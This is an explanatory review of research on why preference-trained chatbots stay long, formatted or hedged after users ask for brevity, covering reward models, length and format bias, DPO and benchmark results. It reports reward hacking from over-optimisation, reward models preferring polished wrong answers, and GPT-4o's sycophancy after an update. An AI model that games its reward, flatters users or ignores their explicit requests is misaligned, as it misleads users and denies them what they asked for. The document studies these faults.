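# Why chatbots stay long, formatted or hedged when users ask for brevity or bluntness

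## How preference training gives a chatbot default habits

Chatbots built on large language models have habits of style, and some persist even when a user asks for something else. A user who asks for two sentences on how to sleep better may get five paragraphs with bullet points, perhaps ending with advice to see a doctor. A common explanation is preference training, in which companies train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers. According to this explanation, people tend to pick the longer and tidier answer, so the chatbot learns to write that way whatever the prompt asks for.

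In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) called the model "often excessively verbose". It attributed this to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to over-optimisation, where further training keeps raising a model's score while its answers get worse. The post has no measurements, and it describes how ChatGPT usually wrote without addressing whether it would give a short answer when a user asked for one.

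### From predicting text to answering questions

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of writing, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model might follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

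In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to imitate them. OpenAI's researchers used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT largely inherited (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). If the written answers are long and full of lists, the model learns to write that way before anyone compares two answers for preference training.

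OpenAI next asked a team of about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the data are noisy. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for the whole answer, without separate scores for correctness and length.

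The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training penalizes the reward model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Over many pairs, this pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down.

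The formula can also convert labellers' choices into scores, which shows how a mild preference becomes a fixed bonus. Suppose labellers see many pairs of equally good answers and pick the longer one 60% of the time. The scores that best fit those choices put the longer answer ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. A higher score for length that doesn't improve the answer is called length bias, and the same effect for lists, bold text and headings is called format bias.

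Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to use. The language model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With no restraint this can go badly wrong. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because some quirk of the reward model gives those tokens a high score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model, which is usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning, and maximise

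average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's current probability and its probability under the starting model. An answer that has become four times as likely contributes log 4, about 1.4, and β sets the penalty per unit. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, but with a small β even a modest bonus for length can move it a long way. An instruction in the prompt can affect both the reward and the penalty, since the reward and the starting model's probabilities both depend on the prompt.

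Many developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers. This works because each reward has one best policy under the penalised objective, so one can also start from a policy and work out which reward it would be best for. That implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio above, up to a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If the choices in the data favour longer answers, DPO can teach the policy to favour them too, just as reinforcement learning can.

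Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the top one, without changing the model itself. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the winner beats a single ordinary answer at most n/(n+1) of the time. For n = 4 this is 80%, because the ordinary answer has one chance in five of being the best of all five. They also showed that the KL distance from the original model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 0.64 for n = 4. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), this is essentially as good a trade between win rate and distance as any policy can achieve. Researchers can therefore use best-of-n to find out which traits a reward model selects for without a training run.

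Training recipes have become more complex since 2022. Tülu 3, an open family of models that Lambert worked on, was trained on about a million supervised examples, then on about a million preference pairs, then briefly with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with many reward signals at once, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, each with its own weight. Preference training is one of several influences on a current chatbot, so it is harder to attribute a habit to it.

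### Defaults and persistence

A default is what a model does about length, format or hedging when the prompt doesn't mention it. Lambert put the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" to two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, one from before preference training and one from after. The earlier version answered in four paragraphs of plain prose. The later one wrote a longer answer, even though its developers had used a length-controlled form of DPO. It included a numbered list of five items, bold labels, and two further sections, on applications and challenges, with four items each. Lambert says the two answers contain similar information. This is only one prompt, chosen to make a point, but it directly compares two versions of the same model, which most complaints about chatty chatbots don't do.

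The prompt didn't ask for brevity, however, so the example doesn't show what happens when a user asks for two sentences. That depends on persistence, the part of a default that remains after the user has explicitly asked for something else. Researchers measure it by comparing the same model's answers to the same questions with and without the instruction.

Measuring how much an instruction changes a model's answers requires running the prompt both with and without it. The violation rate, meaning the share of answers that break an explicit limit stated in the prompt, doesn't capture this change. Suppose the user asks for at most 50 words. One model writes 300 words by default and 90 with the instruction, so the instruction removes 210 words, but the answer is still nearly twice the limit. Another model writes 60 words with or without the instruction. Both have the same violation rate. A model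 that always writes 40 words never breaks the limit, whether or not it responds to instructions.

Attributing persistence to preference training requires comparing the model before and after that training, each with and without the instruction. The result can depend on how persistence is measured. For example, if the earlier version goes from 200 words to 60 when asked for 50, and the later version goes from 300 to 90, the overshoot has grown from 10 words to 40. But both versions kept 30% of their default length, so one could also say that the instruction works as well as before and the later version is longer only because its default is longer. Outsiders can make this comparison only when developers release both versions, as Tülu 3's did. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not published full details of their training.

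### What counts as hedging

Length is easy to count. Hedging is harder, because people use the word for at least three different things.

An epistemic hedge is wording that shows the speaker is unsure, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the last train leaves at eleven." A disclaimer is a warning or referral added to an answer. One of Lambert's sample answers on sleep gives a full list of tips, then suggests talking to a clinician if the problem is persistent or severe, without expressing doubt about the tips. A non-committal answer stays vague or lists the possibilities without taking the position asked for. OpenAI's researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed the factors involved, and offered several outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating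 it. The researchers thought it fairly clear that the pumpkin would explode.

These may well have different causes. OpenAI had told its labellers to reward epistemic humility, and its researchers suspected that the labellers therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. If they were right, InstructGPT's evasiveness came partly from the company's own guidelines, though they had hand-picked the pumpkin prompt to illustrate the fault. A referral to a clinician could instead come from a safety policy. Preference training may even discourage plain expressions of doubt. Lambert warns that preference data can give too much weight to sounding confident, although he also lists hedging among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models. A single "hedging score" would not separate these possible causes.

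### From the labeller's choice to the ignored instruction

To show that labellers' preference for long answers explains why a chatbot writes too much for a user who asked for two sentences, we need separate evidence that the reward is higher for long answers, that training on this reward makes the chatbot write longer answers, and that an explicit request for brevity doesn't remove the habit.

Evidence that a reward model favours a trait does not show that the policy has learned it, or that the policy will keep it when a user objects. A reward model may favour long answers while a strict penalty, or some other reward signal, keeps the policy from changing much. In April 2025, GPT-4o became more sycophantic (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily) after an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes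 together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A habit that does pass into the policy may be only a default, and can disappear as soon as a user objects to it.

The popular explanation is weakest in its claim that preference training by itself makes a model ignore explicit limits. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from. This doesn't show that preference training helped, because InstructGPT had also been through supervised fine-tuning, but it is some evidence against the claim. Preference training might not have that effect because labellers who read the prompt can prefer the answer that follows its instructions.

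When a chatbot fails to follow an instruction, the habit responsible may have come from pretraining or supervised data rather than preference training. These sources can also overlap. OpenAI's supervised examples come from "humans or existing models", and Lambert says that Tülu 3's were mostly synthetic, drawn from models such as GPT-4o. A new model can therefore copy a style that preference training gave to an older one, before its own preference training begins.

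A model may also miss a length limit because it cannot count words or sentences reliably. It produces text in tokens, which do not line up neatly with either. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists writing a summary in a set number of sentences among the constraints that can be challenging for language models, though it was written in 2022 about much weaker systems. The direction of the errors can help distinguish poor counting from a habit of length left over from training. Poor counting should make some answers too short and others too long, whereas the habit should make nearly all the misses too long. Poor counting also cannot explain why a model uses bullet points when asked for plain prose.

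Finally, the company may want the habit. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes a list of default behaviours from OpenAI's published rules for its models, including "Express uncertainty" and being thorough but efficient. A reposted early copy of the *Model Spec* describes a setting, on unless a developer changes it, that gives answers a talkative style and Markdown, the simple markup behind headings and bullet points. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets users and developers override such defaults, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* contrasts them with a relatively small set of rules that nobody can override. On OpenAI's account, a request for two sentences should therefore normally succeed, so product choices are a better explanation for long default answers than for answers that stay long after a user asks for brevity.

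A chatbot's style can also come from its system prompt, a block of instructions that a company or developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Editing this prompt can change the chatbot's behavior overnight. When OpenAI wanted to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy quickly, it edited the system prompt on a Sunday night, then began restoring the older model the next day. A style instruction in the system prompt can compete with the user's own, and a user who sees only a long reply can't easily tell whether the prompt or training caused it.

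## Length and formatting in human comparisons and reward models

### Counting the winners

The easiest check for bias in preference data is to count how often the chosen answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for 2,500 examples from Skywork, a public dataset used to train many of the best open reward models. Labellers chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was a list, and the answer with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. If the answers were otherwise equal, the Bradley-Terry formula would turn these choices into a bonus of about 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon.

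The two answers in a comparison usually differ in much more than length or formatting. If the prompt asks for the symptoms of measles, an answer that names eight will be longer than one that names three, and a labeller who picks the longer answer may want the extra five symptoms. Some lists may have won because the prompt asked for a list. Counting how often longer or bulleted answers win doesn't separate these good reasons from a preference for length or bullet points themselves.

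Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, assume that two things can cause a labeller's choice. One is quality, which depends on how well each answer suits the prompt. The other is what they call artifacts, such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase, which depend on the answers alone. They prove that it is not always possible to tell from ordinary preference data whether artifacts affect the choice.

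Their proof uses an extreme case in which length follows quality perfectly. Suppose, for example, that every answer in a dataset has two units of length for each unit of quality. One rule gives an answer 3 points per unit of quality and nothing for length. Another gives 1 point per unit of quality and 1 per unit of length. An answer with quality 5 has length 10, and both rules give it 15 points. The rules agree on every answer in the dataset, so no amount of such data can show which one the labellers followed, and a reward model could learn either. The rules disagree only about answers whose length isn't twice their quality, such as padded ones, and a policy trained to raise its score may well start producing those.

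Length and quality never match perfectly in real data, so reward models get some evidence that the two differ. But Liu and colleagues point out that both answers in a pair normally address the prompt, so a reward model can learn to compare them without relying much on the prompt. They also give a hypothetical example in which the longer answer wins 80% of the time, so a reward model that only counted tokens would be right 80% of the time.

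### What people reward when they rate answers

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt and the person who wrote it rated each answer from 1 to 100. Their sample has 1,396 participants, 29,347 answers and 21 models. They compared answers to the same prompt while adjusting for which model wrote each one, where it appeared on the screen and eleven other features of the text. Better models may also write more, so adjusting for the model keeps its overall quality from being mistaken for an effect of length.

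Of the twelve features, length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists, headings and bold lines was associated with a score 1.93 points higher, and in refusals or AI disclaimers with a score 2.14 points lower. These differences are modest, given that the best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the association with length was still positive but smaller, at 1.84 points.

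Before chatting, participants rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. The survey didn't ask about length or format. Chen and colleagues built a simple text measure for each of seven qualities, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. On average, people who cared more about a quality did not give detectably more weight to its text measure. They did give higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality, so their stated priorities had some relation to their ratings. But their priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length.

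Length may affect people's preferences by changing how they perceive an answer's other qualities. Participants tended to perceive longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with lists and headings as more helpful. These associations were small, and nobody had independently checked the answers' accuracy, so the longer answers may have been more informative or may only have seemed so.

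Participants' written feedback was more informative about length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in the one under study. The estimate implies that someone who asked for brevity in every other conversation would give length roughly no weight, but this extrapolates well beyond typical participants. When the researchers used only feedback from earlier conversations, the association remained at a little over half the size. Simple text rules found at least one request for a shorter answer from 7% of participants and at least one for a longer answer from 24%. The rules missed around four in five requests, so both shares are probably too low, but they don't support the idea that most people wanted these models to write less.

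People also differed in how much they rewarded length. If those differences follow a bell curve, as the study's statistical model assumes, the estimates imply that about 9% of participants gave longer answers lower ratings. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled ratings can learn the average preference for length and apply it to that 9% too. Personal data did little to fix this. Participants had a median of six conversations each, and the best source of personal information improved predictions of which answer a participant would rate higher by only 0.13 percentage points.

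The median PRISM answer had 57 words, and the dataset's models worked under a length cap, so a longer answer to the same question often had room to add something useful. The 5.56 points therefore don't show that people prefer five paragraphs to two. The study is also observational, so it doesn't show how padding an answer without improving it would affect the rating.

### Changing one feature at a time

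To measure how padding affects an answer's score, researchers have to change the answer's length without changing anything else. This is difficult because a language model that rewrites an answer to make it longer may also correct a mistake or smooth the prose, and a higher score could then reflect those edits.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a method called RATE, in which GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to amplify one feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers discarded the original and compared the two rewrites, so any general polish added by rewriting should mostly cancel out. For length, they told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

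They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, with 100 questions per feature. For length, structure and jargon the questions were single sentences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided. The researchers report two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the reward model scores the amplified answer higher

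miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose differently

A reward model's skew should match people's, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration detects disagreements that skew can miss. For example, if people and a reward model each choose the longer answer in half the pairs, their skews are identical, but they could still disagree about every pair.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7%. This is the study's clearest evidence that length bias is a fault of the reward models, because people who saw the same pairs leaned the other way. The result also fits with PRISM better than it first appears to, because people can like an answer that tells them more and still dislike one that only adds words. GPT-4o's answers were probably fuller than PRISM's 57-word ones to begin with, and the rewriter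 was instructed to add words without adding anything else.

However, the paper's agreement figure implies that all three human judges agreed on only about one in six of these pairs. The overall preference for the shorter version is too large to be an accident of a small sample, but individual judges often preferred the longer one.

The results for structure were very different. The reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, the highest skew in the study, but people favoured it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. By this test, the reward models had mostly learned what people like. A chatbot that answers everything in bullet points may therefore be giving typical judges what they would choose, at least for one-sentence questions. This result is harder to check because the appendix prints the wrong instruction for removing structure, a duplicate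 of the one for removing flattery. This is presumably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the "unstructured" answers may have kept some of their structure.

For jargon, the reward models' skew was 47.5%, meaning they chose the jargon-heavy answer in 47.5% of pairs, while people's was 20.9%. The reward models were therefore close to indifferent to jargon, which people clearly disliked. Miscalibration, the rate at which the reward models disagreed with people, exceeded 50%. Picking the jargon-heavy answer at random in 47.5% of pairs would have produced disagreement in about 49%, so on this feature the reward models predicted people's choices no better than chance.

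In the vagueness test, GPT-4o was told to touch on many aspects of a topic without detail, then to rewrite the answer at roughly the same length with more depth on one aspect. Most of the questions were about research on language processing. The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, and miscalibration was again above 50%. Rewarding breadth in this way could teach a policy to give non-committal answers that cover many points without settling any of them. But the questions didn't ask the model to take a side, and the vague answers didn't need to express doubt. The judges were the researchers, who knew what they were testing. In the example printed in the paper, the vague answer has a series of labelled headings while the specific one is ordinary prose, so formatting could explain some of the preference.

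Across all five features in the study (the fifth was flattery), the presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. The researchers think that reward models amplify slight imbalances in their training data. The 65.5% for lists fits that explanation, but lists are the one feature on which people and reward models agreed. The 54.4% for jargon is a better example, because the labellers slightly favoured jargon while people in the controlled comparison mostly rejected it. Nobody tested the explanation directly by retraining a reward model on balanced versions of the same pairs. All four reward models also learned from one collection, so they are not fully independent cases.

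### When the better-looking answer is wrong

A small bonus for length may do little harm if it only decides between answers of equal quality. It matters more if it can outweigh a factual error. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark by a different group from the one behind *RRM*, tests this on nearly 40 reward models.

Their opening example is a question about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until somebody looks. One reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence answer saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01 points. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

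For each prompt, the benchmark has a correct or appropriate answer and a bad one. Both come in three styles: concise, long in plain text, and long with Markdown. GPT-4o wrote most of the originals, which were long and formatted by default, then removed the Markdown to make the plain-text version and summarised that to make the concise one. In the chat category, the correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise version, 351 in long plain text and 423 with Markdown.

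The good and bad answers each come in three versions, which gives nine pairings. Normal accuracy is the share of pairs a reward model ranks correctly when both answers have the same style, which is the case in three of the pairings. Easy accuracy covers the three pairings where the good answer is the one with greater length or extra Markdown, and hard accuracy covers the three where the bad answer is. A reward model unaffected by style would do equally well on all three measures. The table shows five of the twenty best models overall.

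| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | 86.9% | 66.7% | 37.7% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, but it scored slightly below chance (50%) when the bad answer had the richer style. Thirteen of the top twenty models scored below 50% on these pairings. The model in the fourth row was trained with DPO, and its score comes from the implicit reward described earlier, so the problem can occur without a separate reward model. SOLAR showed the opposite pattern and did best when the bad answer had the richer style.

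Accuracy on the hard pairings depends both on how strongly a reward model favors the style and on how well it can detect the error, so Liu and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that many reward models are closer to judges of style than of substance. In the safety category, where the bad answer either contains harmful material or refuses a harmless request, the Skywork model was right 95.7% of the time over all nine pairings, even though bad answers could run to more than 400 tokens against good ones of about 25. On the hard pairings, its accuracy was only 30.7% for code and 28.4% for mathematics, although the longest versions of the code answers are only about a third longer than the shortest. When a reward model can barely tell a correct program from a faulty one, even a faint preference for style will determine which one it scores higher.

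The summary scores also combine the effects of length and Markdown. Of the three hard pairings, one compares a concise good answer with a long plain bad one, another compares a long plain good answer with a long Markdown bad one, and the third varies both length and Markdown. A low score therefore doesn't show whether length or Markdown misled the model.

Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness score distinguished good answers from bad ones in safety, but the scores for good and bad answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. Scoring length separately doesn't help a reward model detect errors it couldn't detect before.

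### When reward models penalise length

Since RM-Bench came out in October 2024, developers have tried to train the preference for length out of their reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, including the one then leading a standard leaderboard. Three are second-generation Skywork models, and one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model, and had no special training against length bias.

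The researchers used grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, where the final answer is either right or wrong. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters try each problem 100 times, then picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect one (184 words). The Llama model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer with the same final answer, for an average of 477 words. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one.

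| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The older model couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones when their lengths were similar. When the correct solution was far longer, it chose correctly in 84% of cases, most likely because of the length. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was longer. The AllenAI model preferred the wrong solution in 19% of cases when the correct one was concise, and in 44% when the correct one was verbose.

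Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection. They argue that training meant to remove the preference for length has given these models a bias in the opposite direction. A good reward model can reasonably score a 477-word solution to a child's arithmetic problem below a 171-word one, but it should not score a correct solution below a wrong one because of its length. The newer models have a problem by that standard if the padded solutions stayed correct, though the Llama model may have introduced mistakes as it padded them.

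Bharadwaj and colleagues may have seen a milder case when they trained their reward models to disfavour lists. Before this training, the models' preference for structure had matched people's. Afterwards their skew was 10 points lower and their miscalibration had risen from 12.6% to 17.3%, though with so few pairs the rise could easily be chance. If people want the lists, a reward model that stops rewarding them becomes less accurate.

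### Which reward models, and on which answers

Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models generally gave longer answers higher scores on the varied prompts of RewardBench2, a standard test set. The rank correlation between score and length, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.61 for the older model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer ones. These results don't support the conclusion that old reward models favor length and new ones penalize it. But the figures pool answers to different prompts, so they have the usual problems of observational data, including the possibility that longer answers were better.

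For a fairer comparison, the researchers generated 64 answers to each of 512 everyday instructions and correlated score with length within each set. The correlation was +0.17 for the older model, between +0.07 and +0.13 for the three newer Skywork models, and −0.06 for the AllenAI model. On GSM8K problems, it was +0.30 for the older model and within 0.03 of zero for the four newer ones. So the four newer models, which had marked down a padded 477-word solution, showed almost no preference for longer or shorter answers among ordinary solutions to the same kind of problem, and three of them slightly favoured longer answers to everyday instructions. The penalty seems to depend on the kind of padding, or on how far the length exceeds what is normal for the task.

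The tests also measure different things. PRISM shows what correlated with high human ratings, and it is the best of these sources on the data a reward model learns from, but it cannot isolate the effect of length. The paired rewrites can, to the extent that the rewriter changed nothing else, and they can be compared with human choices on the same pairs. RM-Bench and the GSM8K experiment set style against correctness. This leaves less room for dispute about which answer is better, so they show when a style preference is strong enough to cause a mistake. None of these experiments varied whether the prompt asked for a short answer. Cai and colleagues did so by swapping prompts, which provides evidence on whether reward models take account of the request.

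Reward models differ in how they treat length and style, even within the Skywork family. The September 2024 version tested in RM-Bench lost 28 points of accuracy when the bad answer had the richer style. Reward models trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data favoured longer rewrites in 60.1% of pairs. The later "V2" models, despite the similar name, are different models, and they marked down padded mathematics. Different teams ran these tests on different material, so the results don't establish a clear trend. But it was reasonable to say that most of the leading models in RM-Bench favoured length, and AllenAI's newer reward model does not, on either everyday instructions or padded mathematics.

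## Whether reward models take account of what the user asked for

A reward model that gives long answers a bonus may still score a short answer higher when the user asks for one, because it scores each answer together with its prompt. Take two equally good answers to a prompt x, one long and one short, and write the gap between their scores as

Δ(x) = r(x, long answer) − r(x, short answer)

If a reward model has a length bias, Δ is above zero when the prompt doesn't mention length. A request for brevity should lower Δ, but may not lower it enough for the short answer to score higher. Suppose Δ starts at 0.4 points, as in the earlier labelling example. If a request for two sentences lowers it by 1 point, to −0.6, the short answer should win about 65% of comparisons. Training on that reward would teach the policy to write long answers by default and short ones when asked. If the request lowers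 Δ by only 0.1 points, the long answer still scores higher, and training would reward the policy for ignoring the request.

A measurement of length bias on ordinary prompts can't distinguish these two cases. Researchers have to keep the answers fixed and change the prompt.

### Swapping the prompt

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, did this with six small reward models built from Qwen and Llama language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used OpenAssistant, a public dataset in which people ranked several answers to each prompt. They treated the top answer as chosen and the second as rejected, and kept a tenth of the data for testing.

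On the test pairs, the reward models agreed with the human ranking 56% to 64% of the time. The researchers then had the models score the same pairs with different prompts. In one version, they replaced every question with the words "empty prompt". In the other, they gave each pair a question from a different pair, so a reward model might score two descriptions of measles as replies to a request for a poem. Accuracy hardly changed, and the reward models picked the same answer as before in 88% to 92% of pairs with the placeholder and 85% to 90% with the unrelated question.

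Length seems to explain much of this stability. When people preferred an answer 50 to 100 words shorter than the alternative, the three reward models in this part of the analysis scored it higher in only 6% to 15% of pairs. When the preferred answer was 50 to 100 words longer, they scored it higher in 80% to 92%. People chose the longer answer in about 60% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer answer would have matched their choices about as often as these reward models did.

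The prompt swap is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a reward model may be able to detect the better of two answers without the question. A teacher comparing two essays would often pick the same one without seeing their title. To find out whether a reward model ignores requests, researchers need pairs in which one answer follows the request and the other doesn't.

### Adding a word limit

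For their second test, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each chosen answer twice while keeping its meaning. The two rewrites usually differed in length. The researchers picked a number between the two lengths and added an instruction to answer in that many words or fewer. For example, if one rewrite has 60 words and the other 100, a limit of 80 makes the shorter one correct. The six reward models picked the compliant answer 49% to 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

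A score of 50% can have different causes, however. The paper describes the procedure for upper limits, but its definition of a length constraint also includes minimums, such as 80 words or more, and the test set probably mixes the two. In an even mix, a reward model that always picked the longer answer would get every minimum right and every maximum wrong, and so score 50%. If the set had only upper limits, a score of 50% would mean that the longer answer scored higher only half the time, perhaps because the limit had cancelled out part of a preference for length. The same pairs would have to be scored without the limit to tell which explanation is right. Either way, these reward models didn't reliably favor answers that met the limit, but the limit may have had some effect on their scores.

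When Cai and colleagues trained reward models from the same six language models on examples with length limits, accuracy on this test rose to between 84% and 95%. Small reward models can therefore learn to compare an answer's length with a stated number, so their size didn't cause the failure. The models didn't learn this from the ordinary OpenAssistant comparisons, probably because few prompts in that dataset set a word limit.

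This also limits how far the result generalises, because all six models learned from this one dataset. A bigger preference dataset with more instructions in its prompts might teach a reward model to follow limits without any special method. The test set for the prompt swaps was also small (the percentages are consistent with a total of 368 pairs). A reward model that can't judge whether an answer exceeds 80 words might still respond to a plain request for a short answer, which doesn't require counting.

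### Describing the user's taste

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the user's preferences in a written profile. Each profile gives one of two preferences for verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. One user might like "detailed, comprehensive explanations with thorough elaboration" while another wants brief, direct answers. The full profile also includes about 200 statements of the user's values, such as how much God or politics matters to them. These come from real respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey.

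GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers with opposing stances to 24 questions, such as whether to believe in God, then rewrote each answer in contrasting styles. The verbose versions average 218 words and the concise ones 49, so the difference should be obvious without counting words. The two answers in each comparison differ in one style trait, in stance, or in both. The researchers tested two Skywork reward models and four general language models prompted to act as judges, including GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

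Without a user profile, most of the six models preferred the verbose answer, although Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the concise one. Adding a profile improved accuracy considerably. The best model picked the answer that suited the user 42% of the time without a profile and about 75% of the time with a full one, compared with 50% for guessing. With the same kind of profile, accuracy was similar for verbosity, reading difficulty and confidence, and about 3 percentage points lower for warmth.

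Ghate and colleagues compare the 75% with accuracy above 99% when a model gets only the statements relevant to the question, and conclude that reward models struggle to find the relevant facts in a long profile. This is plausible, but the 99% partly reflects how they built the test. They kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time from the relevant statements alone, and GPT-4.1 is more capable than the GPT-4.1-Mini they tested. Some of the 25-point gap may therefore reflect the difference between GPT-4.1 and the weaker models in the test.

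The result most relevant to brevity comes from pairs in which one answer takes a stance that fits the user's values but is in the wrong style, while the other is in the right style but takes the wrong stance. When the instructions didn't say which should take priority, all six models favoured the answer in the right style, by an average of 33 percentage points, or about two pairs in three. The profiles had about 200 statements about values and only four about style, so the researchers repeated the test with four of each to check whether this imbalance affected the result, and the models still favoured the answer in the right style.

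The paper interprets this result as a bias towards style over substance, which is fair, but the result also suggests that these models respond to a stated style preference. Half the profiles ask for each option, so a model that ignored the profile and always picked the verbose answer would match the user's preferred style only half the time. The models matched it in two pairs out of three, so they must have used the profile. This is more encouraging for a user who asks for brevity than the word-limit test.

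### Leaving the preference implicit

People often show what kind of answer they need without asking for a style. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can infer this need, using 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers with different style profiles. Each profile sets levels of formality, technicality, objectivity, structure and conciseness. Conciseness has five levels, from terse to verbose.

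To keep the answers distinct, any two profiles for the same task must differ by at least 8 levels in total. In an example about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, highly formal answer and a verbose, casual one differ by 4 levels each on conciseness, formality and objectivity, 3 on structure and 2 on technicality, for a total of 17.

A language model then wrote a prompt for each of the four answers. Each prompt describes a situation in which that answer would be the best, without naming its style. The terse definition is matched to a request from someone preparing legal documents, and the chatty one to a request from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. With two paraphrases of each prompt, there are 12 prompts per task.

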